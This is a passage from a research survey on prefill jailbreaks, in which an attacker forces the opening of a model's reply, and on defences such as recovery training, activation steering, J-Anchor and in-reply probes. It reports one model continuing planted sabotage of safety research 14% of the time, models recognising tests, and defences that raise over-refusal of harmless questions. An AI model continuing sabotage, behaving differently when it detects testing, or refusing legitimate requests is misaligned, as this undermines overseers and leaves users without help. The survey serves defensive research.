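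In a jailbreak test, resistance protects people whatever its cause, but it might depend on some clumsy feature of the test's openings that a careful attacker would avoid. The results on style are mildly reassuring, since a more natural style should mainly make models less likely to notice a forced opening. However, those results come from tests of harmless preferences, and models may resist harmful openings for other reasons.

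The problem is more serious when researchers use inserted text to stand in for a model's own misbehaviour. They might write a transcript in which the model has begun to sabotage a project, then check whether it continues. A model that detects that it didn't write the transcript may stop for that reason, and so look safer than it would be if it had started the sabotage itself. In one such test, Opus 4.5 correctly labelled 88% of the transcripts as not its own. However, the researchers had no transcripts of serious misbehaviour that the model had produced itself, so they could not check how often it would mislabel those.

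### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than its other recent models. The main evidence is an automated audit of about 2,900 sessions per model, in which an AI investigator tries to draw out bad behaviour and a judge model scores the result. One score measures how a model behaves after the investigator adds harmful turns to the conversation as if the model had written them. On this measure, Mythos 5 scored about the same as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8.

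This score covers complete inserted turns, after which the model begins a new reply, rather than an unfinished reply that the model must continue. Anthropic considers the unfinished reply a more powerful technique, but has not generally offered it to outside users since Claude Opus 4.6. The audit therefore measures a related attack that is probably less severe than a response-prefix jailbreak. Its scores also depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models within the audit, so they cannot be compared with the percentages for open-weight models.

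The audit tested Mythos 5 without the safeguards that surround Fable 5. In a smaller set of sessions with safeguards on, Fable 5 appeared less open to misuse overall than Opus 4.8. In more than half of those conversations, the safeguards rerouted at least one request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. These sessions are some evidence that the public system is safer than the model alone, but they do not isolate the effect of inserted text.

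Later in June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but slightly more susceptible to prefills. Two models released that month therefore did worse against prefills than some of their predecessors, so general progress in safety training does not reliably reduce the problem. The June results may not describe the newest models, since Anthropic released further versions on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

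The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos 5 for the same system card. It gave the model transcripts in which an AI research agent had begun to undermine safety research, and checked whether the model continued the sabotage. Mythos 5 actively continued it 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The test did not involve a jailbreak by a user, and Mythos 5 did not undermine the research when the transcript contained no sabotage. The institute is unsure what the result implies for real use, where a model may never encounter such a transcript. It considers the increase noteworthy because a model that begins to misbehave might be more likely to persist.

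Prefill awareness makes the earlier models' low rates hard to interpret, since those models may have stopped partly because they recognised a test. When asked, all the models could distinguish the institute's tests from real use. Mythos 5 was the best at this, so its higher rate is unlikely to be explained by a weaker ability to recognise tests. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not use that ability while it works, and the institute could not rule out that any of the models were using it without mentioning it.

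## Can training teach a model to recover from a bad opening?

Further training can teach a model to refuse after someone else has begun its reply. In several open-weight models, it has cut the success rate of short forced openings on harmful requests from more than half to a few per cent. But some methods that work well against jailbreaks in the user's message do little against a forced opening.

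### Recovery examples

In 2024, Qi and colleagues tried the most direct remedy for shallow alignment. They trained a model on "safety recovery examples", which are replies that begin to answer a harmful request and then refuse. If a lentil soup recipe were forbidden, a recovery example might read "1. Rinse the lentils. I cannot help with this recipe." The turn is abrupt because the researchers join a refusal to the beginning of a harmful answer.

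Each example combines a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. Training minimises

*L*(*θ*) = *α* × E[−log *P*_θ(*r* | *x*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ)] + (1 − *α*) × E[−log *P*_θ(*y*′ | *x*′)].

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, E is an average over training examples, and *P*_θ is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. The negative logarithm is close to 0 when that probability is high and grows as the probability falls. The part weighted by *α* therefore rewards the model for refusing after the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer. The part weighted by 1 − *α* uses harmless requests *x*′ and the original model's answers *y*′, so that the model keeps answering those requests as before. Training never rewards the model for writing the harmful tokens, because they appear only as context.

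Qi and colleagues set *α* to 0.2. In half of the safety examples *k* is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100, so only about a tenth of the objective's weight falls on replies that begin badly. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful examples and on harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The table gives the attack success rate when they forced the beginning of a harmful answer.

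| Forced tokens | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's predictions also moved further from those of its base model at later positions in a harmful answer, so the training deepened the alignment. On a general helpfulness test, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Recovery training also helped against attacks that don't use a prefill. The success rate of attacks that add disruptive strings to AdvBench requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, which makes sense if those strings work mainly by changing how the reply opens.

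This was a starting point, on a small model from 2023. Both the training and the tests used the beginning of a harmful answer as the opening, and all four lengths tested fell within the trained range of 1 to 100 tokens. The *Any-Depth Alignment* tests described earlier showed that performance drops on much longer openings.

### Refusing at any position

A recovery example shows the model only one place to turn back, although a harmful answer of 100 tokens offers about 100 such places. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, train the model on all of them. Their method, DeRTa, adds a second term to the recovery loss:

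*L*(*θ*) = E[−log *P*_θ(*r* | *x*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ₋₁)] + E[−Σ log *P*_θ("sorry" | *x*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₜ₋₁)],

where the sum runs over every position *t* in the harmful answer. At each position, the added term raises the probability that the next word is "sorry", whatever the harmful answer would have said there.

Yuan and colleagues did not report a success rate for ordinary prefills. Their closest test removed the conversation format, so that the model treated the request as text to complete. They also tested requests hidden in a programming task, where the harmful content appears only as the model fills in the code. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 70B.

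| Safety training | Text completion | Code completion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| With recovery examples | 25.0% | 88.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| With both | 4.0% | 21.5% |

Recovery examples helped a great deal with text completion but not at all with code. Training at every position helped with both, which suggests that a single turn per example teaches a narrower skill. The researchers also checked whether the model gave harmful steps before it apologised, and found that it almost always refused first.

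A model trained to say "sorry" at any point in a response could say it and then still answer the harmful request. To test this, Yuan and colleagues forced the model to begin its response with a refusal followed by a retraction. The model still responded safely to every request they tried.

The method made over-refusal much worse. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 18.8% with ordinary safety training to 64.0%. Adding 200 of these questions to the training data lowered it to 18.0%, but the average success rate of six attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The researchers tested on the remaining XSTest questions, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of harmless questions.

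Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace part of the problem to direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. It uses pairs of replies and widens the gap in probability between the better and the worse one. Suppose that since training began, the safe reply has become *a* times as likely and the harmful reply *b* times as likely. In a simplified analysis that treats each reply as a single token, the push towards the safe reply is proportional to

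*w* = *b*^β / (*a*^β + *b*^β),

where *β* is a setting that the researchers fix at 0.5. At the start *a* and *b* are both 1, and *w* is 0.5. Once the safe reply is ten times as likely as it was and the harmful reply a tenth as likely, *w* has fallen to 0.09. If the model began with a 1% chance of refusing after a bad opening, that chance is still only 10%, yet the training has nearly stopped raising it.

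Zhao and colleagues therefore separate the two aims. One part of their loss trains the model to refuse after a random piece of a harmful answer, at a strength that does not fade as the gap widens. The other part lowers the probability of the harmful answer itself. A refined version gives extra weight to words that mark the switch to refusal, such as "cannot". Each token's weight is the fifth root of the ratio of its probability under a safety-trained model to its probability under a reference model, so a token that safety training has made 32 times as likely counts double.

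| Training | Llama 3 8B, prefill success | Gemma 2 2B, prefill success |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.7% | 34.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| Recovery examples | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Two aims | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| Two aims, weighted tokens | 3.4% | 0.5% |

Recovery examples accounted for most of the improvement, and adding unlearning and token weights brought smaller gains. The training was less effective against attacks spread across several messages. Even the strongest version only reduced their success rate on Llama 3 8B from 52.1% to 44.7%.

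Weighting the tokens also raised the refusal rate on XSTest from 40.9% to 44.0% in Llama 3 8B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the random cuts are the cause. If a cut comes early, the supplied text may contain nothing harmful yet, and the model then learns to refuse after harmless words. A cut after "1." in the soup example would teach it to refuse after a bare list number. Over-refusal did not get worse with more training, and it often fell over the ten passes through the data.

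Recovery training could also interfere with ordinary prefilling, because in Qi and colleagues' data every reply with a supplied opening ends in a refusal. Also training the model to finish half-written answers to harmless requests would address this problem.

### Disrupting harmful internal states

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training act on the model's activations, so they do not depend on examples of replies that begin harmfully and then change to a refusal. Circuit breakers change the activations that arise while the model produces harmful content, so that they no longer lead to a harmful answer. According to Xie and colleagues, the reply then tends to break down into gibberish rather than turn into a refusal.

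Latent adversarial training searches for changes to a model's activations that make it behave harmfully, then trains the model to resist those changes (Coalson and Hong, 2026, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*). A forced opening also pushes the model into a state from which it is likely to comply, so training against many such states could protect against openings that aren't in the training data.

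In tests by Xie and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the success rate of forced openings from 86.8% to 0.6%, and latent adversarial training cut it to 0.0%. Zhao and colleagues found a much weaker effect for circuit breakers in a model of the same family and size, where the rate fell from 54.7% to 33.8%. The two studies used different harmful requests and test procedures, and neither shows which difference matters. A near-zero rate in one test is therefore weak evidence that circuit breakers will stop other forced openings.

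Gibberish also makes these methods harder to evaluate. A judge that checks only for harmful content scores it the same as a clear refusal, even though a user with a legitimate question learns nothing from it, not even that the model has declined. Comparisons need a separate check on whether the defended model still writes sensible replies.

### Refusal without its usual signal

In DeepRefusal, Xie and colleagues train a model to refuse even while its refusal direction is weakened. They first find this direction in the original model. At each training step, they randomly select layers, and then token positions within those layers, each with probability 0.5. They remove the part of the activations along the refusal direction at the selected positions, which affects about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token position.

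DeepRefusal also includes recovery examples with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Xie and colleagues tested the two components separately on Llama 3 8B.

| Training | Success with a forced opening | Success with the refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Recovery examples only | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Weakened refusal signal only | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% |

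Each ingredient protects against one attack and does almost nothing against the other, so a model can learn to refuse without its usual signal and still be unable to recover from a bad opening. Even with recovery examples, forced openings succeeded 76.2% of the time when the researchers recalculated the refusal direction during training instead of fixing it in advance.

Over-refusal rises with the amount of interference. In tests on 200 harmless prompts, the model refused 20.0% after training on recovery examples alone, 28.5% when the researchers also removed the direction with a probability of 0.5, and 49.5% when they removed it everywhere. The lightest setting they tried, a probability of 0.1, cut the success rate of prefill attacks from 3.0% to 0.0%. The stronger settings mainly add protection against other attacks.

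Coalson and Hong take the idea further with fail-closed alignment. They borrow the term from safety engineering, where a fail-closed system stops when one of its parts breaks. They want refusal to have several independent causes, so that losing one does not disable it. Their method first finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing. It then blocks that direction and trains the model to refuse without it. The next round finds another direction, blocks both and trains the model again. There are ten rounds in all. A separate loss term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

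In Llama 3 8B, this produced the intended redundancy. Removing all ten directions at once raised the share of harmful replies only from 0% to 1%. When Coalson and Hong blocked only the latest direction in each round, the same removal raised the share to 97%, because the model could keep relying on directions it had learned earlier.

The training data contained no half-written harmful answers. Coalson and Hong then tested forced openings of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens. The average success rate across these lengths and five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. It was at most 5.5% in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% in Llama 3 8B.

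This split is not visible in the average because Llama 3 8B alone contributes about 17 of the 21.7 points. The same model was the most resistant of the five to jailbreaks in the user's message, where six attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on average. A model's resistance to rewritten prompts is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to a forced opening.

Xie and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B and found a prefill success rate of 83.7% without recovery examples. Two different ways of strengthening the refusal signal failed in much the same way when the training included no replies that had already begun. One plausible reason is that a forced opening takes effect only after the model has read the prompt, and extra refusal directions would not help if the opening overrode them all. This does not always happen, since the Gemma and Qwen models had good results, and nobody has explained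 why Llama differs. Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may need explicit training on prefills. They compared their prefill results only with undefended models, so it is unclear how their method compares with recovery training.

They did compare over-refusal. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B answered 50 harmless XSTest questions after each kind of training.

| Training | Questions answered |
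|---|---|
| None added | 98% |
| Recovery examples | 26% |
| Latent adversarial training | 60% |
| DeepRefusal | 70% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 92% |

Zhao and colleagues found no such increase in over-refusal from recovery training. In their Llama 3 8B model, recovery examples changed the refusal rate on XSTest from 40.9% to 39.6%. The tests differ greatly between the two studies, with the unmodified model refusing 2% of questions in one and 40.9% in the other. The training data probably matters as well. Coalson and Hong included 200 other XSTest questions in the training data for fail-closed alignment, which gives their method an advantage on this test. Over-refusal may depend more on the harmless examples in the training data than on whether the model learns to recover.

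### Seven defences on the same models

Brugere and colleagues ran the broadest direct comparison, testing seven defences on eight open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their own method, INSEP, makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the refusal direction and trains the model to refuse after varied openings. They retrained every defence three times per model, using the defence's published default settings.

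The comparison includes circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. ART and ReFAT train a model to keep refusing after it loses the refusal direction, and AMRA disguises the refusal signal to make it harder for an attacker to find. Booster is meant to protect a model from harmful fine-tuning. The table gives the average harm rating of replies under forced openings, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of attacks succeeded.

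| Defence | Mean harm | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.008 |
| INSEP | 0.036 | 0.002 to 0.231 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.161 | 0.010 to 0.475 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.200 | 0.006 to 0.668 |
| Booster | 0.273 | 0.074 to 0.418 |
| ART | 0.286 | 0.070 to 0.417 |
| No added defence | 0.339 | 0.090 to 0.773 |
| ReFAT | 0.503 | 0.149 to 0.682 |

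ReFAT made forced openings more harmful in seven of the eight models, so a defence built for one attack can weaken a model against another. When Brugere and colleagues added their training on forced openings to ReFAT in Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score fell from 0.532 to 0.199, which was still higher than the undefended model's 0.101.

Latent adversarial training had the lowest harm by a wide margin, but some of the models trained with it were no longer useful. Llama-3.2-1B trained this way refused about 87% of harmless requests. AMRA reached a harm score of 0.006 on Gemma 2 2B, but only 19% of that model's replies were coherent and 17% addressed the question. ART often evaded questions. When asked about writing a provocative blog headline, for example, it replied that it did not understand the words.

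To keep such models from ranking first, Brugere and colleagues combine harm with quality:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, *M* / *M*₀).

Directness is the share of replies that try to answer the question. *M* is the defended model's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and *M*₀ is the original model's accuracy. Because the formula takes the minimum, a model that refuses everything cannot make up for it with good grammar.

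INSEP has the best overall score on all eight models, but that score averages harm over five attacks, four of which edit the model's parameters. If we apply the formula to forced openings alone, using the published averages, INSEP scores higher than latent adversarial training on five models and lower on three. On Mistral-7B, latent adversarial training scores 0.90 and INSEP 0.69, because both models answer harmless requests well but INSEP leaves a harm score of 0.231. On Llama-3.2-1B, latent adversarial training scores 0.09 and INSEP 0.90. Latent adversarial training can therefore give excellent protection without ruining the model, but at its default settings the results vary greatly between models.

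Default settings also affected circuit breakers, which barely reduced harm in Qwen2.5-7B (0.098, compared with 0.101 for the undefended model). After 100 trials of other settings, one of the best versions had a harm score of 0.013, and 96% of its replies were coherent. The search rewarded low harm under forced openings, and this result comes from a single training run, so it shows what the method can achieve with tuning rather than what a developer should expect. Still, it suggests that results with default settings understate how well some of the defences can work.

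The comparison also offers some evidence on whether recovery carries over to unfamiliar openings. ART trains on the beginnings of harmful answers, while the tests used affirmations and titles. Models trained with ART had an average harm score only slightly below that of the undefended models, and three scored higher than their undefended versions. Recovery learned from one kind of opening may not have transferred to another, but ART also changes the model in other ways that could explain the result. INSEP, whose training openings were closer in form to those in the tests, did much better. A fairer test of transfer would use one method to train two copies of the same model, one on harmful beginnings and the other on affirmations, and then test each copy on both kinds of opening.

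### Removing the defence by further training

Anyone who can change a model's parameters can train it to comply with harmful requests again. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model lost less of its safety than the original when they trained it further on harmless data. Training on harmful examples still made it unsafe, although in several cases attacks succeeded less often than on the original model.

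Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data for 100 steps. The seven defended versions then had harm scores between 0.705 and 0.790, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. INSEP scored 0.717, keeping almost none of its advantage. This was one small model, but such different defences all failed, which suggests that a learned ability to recover from a bad opening is not hard to remove with fine-tuning.

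Protecting a model against fine-tuning does not teach it to recover from a bad opening either. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering with its parameters. Forced openings succeeded against this version 53.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the original model.

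## Can a running model be brought back to refusing without retraining?

Several methods intervene while a model is writing, without changing its parameters. In small open-weight models, the best cut the success rate of forced openings from well over half to a few per cent. Some work only if the model detected that the request was harmful before it began to reply. Whoever runs the model must also choose to use these methods.

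### How J-Anchor works

Yang, Zhao and Li found that the refusal signal fades as a forced opening goes on, and they designed J-Anchor to counter this. The method measures the signal before the opening begins and raises it again when it drops. J-Anchor uses the scale described earlier, on which harmless text averages 0.

J-Anchor first records a refusal score *R*ₐ and a harm score *H*ₐ at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before any of the forced words. Yang, Zhao and Li call this point the anchor. With one layer and one refusal direction, the rest of the method reduces to three rules.

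The gate decides whether to intervene at all:

intervene if max(*R*ₐ, *H*ₐ) > 0.75.

The target sets how strong the refusal signal should be:

*T* = *ρ* × max(*R*ₐ, *H*ₐ),

where *ρ* is 2 for Gemma 4 and 3 for the other models. The correction then changes the activations **h**ₜ at position *t*, where the current refusal score is *R*ₜ:

**h**ₜ ← **h**ₜ + ‖**h**ₜ‖ × *σ* × max(*T* − *R*ₜ, 0) × **u**.

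Here **u** is the refusal direction, ‖**h**ₜ‖ is the length of the activations, and *σ* converts the score back to its original units.

Suppose a request gives *R*ₐ = 2.0 and *H*ₐ = 1.5. The larger score is above 0.75, so the gate opens, and with *ρ* = 3 the target is 6.0. If the refusal score has fallen to 0.5 at a forced token, the gap is 5.5. With *σ* = 0.02, J-Anchor adds a push along the refusal direction equal to 11% of the length of the activations. A harmless request with scores of 0.2 and 0.4 would not open the gate, and the model would reply as usual.

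Once the model starts writing its own words, J-Anchor corrects the refusal score only if it drops below its anchor value, which is 2.0 in the example. It would leave a score of 2.5 unchanged, but would again push a score of 1.0 towards 6.0. The full method uses several refusal directions per layer, applies corrections between 40% and 85% of the way through the model's layers, and averages the gate over three layers.

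J-Anchor amplifies the refusal signal as well as restoring it, because the target is two or three times the original signal, although Yang, Zhao and Li describe this as restoring lost refusal. The harm score can also set the target, so a model that recognised harm but had only a weak tendency to refuse is still pushed strongly towards refusing. Raising *ρ* lowered attack success further but increased over-refusal. The model needs no training, but the researchers used labelled harmful and harmless requests to choose the layers for the gate.

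J-Anchor changes activations only from the start of the reply onwards. An experiment by Kwon suggests that this helps avoid refusals of harmless requests. Adding the harm direction to the reply alone made Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones after a forced opening. Adding it to the request as well raised these figures to 58% and 40%. Kwon's explanation is that changing the activations of a harmless request makes the model interpret it as harmful.

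### Checking again during the reply

Any-Depth Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues, uses their observation that a model often refuses when the assistant's marker appears again partway through a harmful reply. At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far and adds the marker to the copy.

In the "rethinking" version, the model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns it and stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the reply continues. In the probe version, a linear probe reads the activations at the inserted marker, so the model writes nothing extra. The software stops the reply if the probe detects harm.

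Probes at the inserted marker classified more than 99.5% of validation examples correctly across several model families, and consistently outperformed probes at the last word the model had written. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart just before the reply but became easier to distinguish as it grew. Checking during the reply therefore makes use of evidence that isn't available before it starts.

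Zhang and colleagues forced Gemma 2 9B to begin its answers with 500 tokens of harmful text, using four sets of requests. The undefended model refused at most 1.3% of the time, and a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time. The rethinking version refused 79% to 94% of the time, and the probe version stopped at least 99.7% of replies. Rethinking also brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95% with 500 forced tokens.

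The probe version also kept more of its protection than the recovery-trained model after further training on harmless data. After 50 steps, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate with 100 forced tokens had fallen from 90% to 10%. The probe version still stopped more than 99% of replies after 1,000 steps.

A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, however long the reply is. That is roughly what it takes to write one more token, because the software reuses the calculations it has already made for the conversation. A guard model, a separate model that classifies text, has to read the reply from the beginning, which took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a reply of 10,000 tokens.

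The total extra computation depends on how often the software checks. One extra token per check adds about 1% to the computation for generating a response if the checks come every 100 tokens, and 4% if they come every 25. Rethinking can generate up to 20 tokens per check, so it can add up to 20% or 80% at the same intervals. Zhang and colleagues call the overhead of Any-Depth Alignment negligible, which is fair for the probe version but not for frequent rethinking.

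Some harmful text can also reach the user before a check catches it. In tests with jailbreaks in the user's message, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if any check flagged the reply, however late. By that measure, the probe version cut attack success on Gemma 2 9B from more than 50% to 2%. A service could hold back each stretch of text until it passes a check, which would delay the reply slightly.

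### J-Anchor against other defences

Yang, Zhao and Li compared J-Anchor with both versions of Any-Depth Alignment and with three methods that steer activations towards refusal. The simplest of the three adds a fixed refusal direction to the model's activations on every request. CAST adds one only when the activations suggest that the request is harmful, and AlphaSteer learns a correction designed to leave the activations for harmless requests almost unchanged.

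The short opening was the same for every request, and the long one was the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer to the particular request. The table gives attack success rates on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, with the short opening first and the long one second.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% / 90.4% | 67.7% / 90.7% | 77.3% / 91.7% | 82.7% / 92.3% |
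| Fixed refusal direction | 42.8% / 87.5% | 5.8% / 67.7% | 82.8% / 91.1% | 85.6% / 93.9% |
| CAST | 53.4% / 86.9% | 36.1% / 92.7% | 74.1% / 89.5% | 59.1% / 77.6% |
| AlphaSteer | 20.5% / 89.8% | 43.1% / 90.4% | 56.9% / 85.6% | 83.1% / 93.6% |
| Any-Depth, rethinking | 1.0% / 6.4% | 0.3% / 14.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Any-Depth, probe | 0.3% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.3% | 4.8% / 8.9% |
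| J-Anchor | 1.0% / 0.3% | 3.8% / 11.5% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The three steering methods did little against long openings. J-Anchor and Any-Depth Alignment worked much better, though neither was best on every model. J-Anchor did worst on Qwen3-8B with a long opening, where the probe version of Any-Depth Alignment stopped every attack. On two other sets of harmful requests, attacks never succeeded more than 5% of the time against J-Anchor.

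A defence that refuses everything would also do well in this table, so the next one gives the share of 250 harmless XSTest questions that each model refused. Yang, Zhao and Li used two judge models. WildGuard's figure comes first and DeepSeek-Flash's second.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% / 6.8% | 4.0% / 2.8% | 6.0% / 4.4% | 12.0% / 9.2% |
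| Fixed refusal direction | 60.8% / 60.4% | 32.8% / 32.0% | 27.6% / 24.4% | 80.0% / 77.6% |
| CAST | 6.8% / 5.6% | 4.4% / 3.2% | 6.4% / 4.0% | 16.8% / 16.0% |
| AlphaSteer | 8.0% / 7.2% | 2.4% / 1.6% | 46.0% / 44.0% | 17.6% / 14.4% |
| Any-Depth, rethinking | 40.8% / 11.6% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 37.6% / 18.8% |
| Any-Depth, probe | 8.4% / 6.8% | 21.2% / 3.2% | 40.8% / 4.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% |
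| J-Anchor | 7.6% / 7.2% | 5.6% / 5.2% | 6.4% / 6.8% | 16.0% / 15.6% |

J-Anchor caused little over-refusal according to either judge, but its advantage over the probe version depends on the judge. WildGuard rated the probe version far worse on three models, while DeepSeek-Flash rated it slightly better than J-Anchor on all four. The judges may differ in how they treat a helpful answer that the software has cut short. Their ratings also differed for undefended models. On a second set of harmless requests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 22.0% according to WildGuard and 1.0% according to DeepSeek-Flash.

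The models kept most of their mathematical ability under J-Anchor. Each model scored within 3 percentage points of its undefended version on two sets of 100 problems, a difference that could be due to chance. The fixed refusal direction cut Llama's score on the easier set from 84% to 4%. Rethinking changed no scores, while the probe version lowered them by up to 12 points.

The probe version's largest losses in mathematics and its highest attack success rates were on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Zhang and colleagues had released no probes for these models, so Yang, Zhao and Li trained their own. On the models with released probes, mathematics scores fell by no more than 3 points. Some of the weakness may therefore come from the new probes rather than the method.

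J-Anchor's success may come more from its gate and repeated corrections than from the Jacobian lens, the tool it uses to find the refusal directions. When the researchers replaced those directions with an ordinary refusal direction, computed as a difference between averages, attack success was 0.0% to 4.8% for short openings and 1.6% to 17.9% for long ones, only a little worse than with J-Anchor. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary direction, because the researchers chose its settings using the short-opening tests themselves.

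All the short-opening results come from a single wording, and no attacker in the study tried to get around J-Anchor. The over-refusal tests had no prefills, so they do not show directly whether ordinary prefilling still works. For requests that do not open the gate, prefilling should work as before, because the gate's decision does not depend on the prefilled text.

### Examples placed in the conversation

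A developer who cannot read or change a model's activations can still use sample exchanges in the prompt to show it how to return to refusing. In the exchanges that worked best for Xue and colleagues, the reply agreed and then refused, as in "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup. However, I can't share it."

These samples brought the success rate of attacks with a six-token forced opening below 16% on AdvBench in eight of nine small models. They helped far less on SorryBench, which covers a wider range of requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.6% on AdvBench but only from 42.0% to 41.3% on SorryBench. Xue and colleagues suggest that how well the method works often depends on how closely the samples resemble the request, which a developer cannot know in advance.

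More samples helped, and the researchers considered eight a good balance between protection and length. But the protection weakened when the user's message also contained another jailbreak. With samples in place, attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded 10% of the time when they used only a forced opening, and between 72% and 78% of the time when they combined it with another jailbreak.

Most of the models also refused many more harmless requests, and larger models did no better. In every sample, the request is harmful and the response ends in refusal, so a model may copy the "however" and refuse even when a request is harmless. Adding samples in which harmless requests get complete answers might reduce the problem, as similar examples do in recovery training.

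Later studies of sample exchanges have tested attacks in the user's message instead of forced openings. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined plain refusal samples with two kinds of system prompt, one telling the model that it was a safe assistant and the other describing its task as giving safe answers. One of the six attacks asked the model to open its answer agreeably.

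On AdvBench, adding the samples to the first prompt changed the share of safe replies by between −1.9 and +4.5 percentage points in four models that did not reason before answering. Adding them to the second prompt changed it by between −13.6 and +0.1 points. In a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, the samples lowered the share by 13.2 points with the first prompt and 15.9 with the second. Wang, Yang and colleagues recommend combining samples with the first kind of prompt, but this combination lowered safety slightly on average across all four of their request sets. The system prompt alone helped more, raising the share of safe replies from 75.6% to 98.8% in Qwen3-8B without reasoning.

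*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one sample refusal at the end of the input to counter attacks that fill a long message with fake exchanges in which an assistant complies. The defence adds the same small number of tokens however long the attack is. A forced opening would still come after the sample refusal, so success against these long messages does not show that the method would work against forced openings.

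### Monitors that read only the request

A monitor that reads only the request gives the same result with or without a forced opening, because the opening comes later and cannot change what the monitor reads. The monitor can be a separate classifier that reads the text or a probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Kwon points out that many production systems already place a classifier there.

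As a monitor, Kwon's probe flagged every AdvBench request that the model answered after a forced opening, and it flagged no ordinary harmless instructions. But it wrongly flagged 12% of the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. The model did worse, refusing 59% of a sample of such questions when it wrote its own opening.

When harmful requests are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 1,000 look harmful but aren't. A monitor that flags every harmful request and 12% of those that only look harmful raises 220 alarms, of which 120 are false. A provider might therefore respond to an alarm with a second check instead of an immediate refusal.

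The broader training that raised the probe's false alarm rate to 64% barely changed how well it ranked unsafe questions above safe ones (AUC was 0.79 before and 0.78 after). The training seems mainly to have raised all the scores, so a higher threshold might remove many of the false alarms but would also lose some of the added detections.

Disguised requests are harder for such a monitor to catch because the disguise changes the text it reads. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes in three models on plain harmful and harmless requests. The probes read only the last position before the reply and missed many jailbreaks that rewrote the request. Signs of harm often appeared at earlier words but did not reach that last position. Flagging a request whenever any single word looked harmful caused too many false alarms. A model of how the activations changed from word to word recovered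 many of the missed jailbreaks with far fewer false alarms.

J-Anchor's gate has a similar weakness because it too relies on a reading taken before the reply. Chua and colleagues found that requests disguised as computer code suppressed both the harm and refusal signals at that stage. With those signals suppressed, the gate would probably stay closed and J-Anchor would do nothing. Any-Depth Alignment has a better chance of catching such a request because it also checks the answer.

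Checking both the request and the reply catches more attacks than checking only one. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that nearly every jailbreak technique it tested could be detected by at least one safety filter. But each added filter also produces false alarms. Two filters that each flag 5% of harmless requests would together flag almost 10% if their mistakes were independent.

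### Who can use these methods

The choice of method depends on which parts of the system a person controls.

| Method | What it requires | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| J-Anchor | Reading and changing activations throughout the reply | Whoever runs the model |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | Reading activations during the reply | Whoever runs the model |
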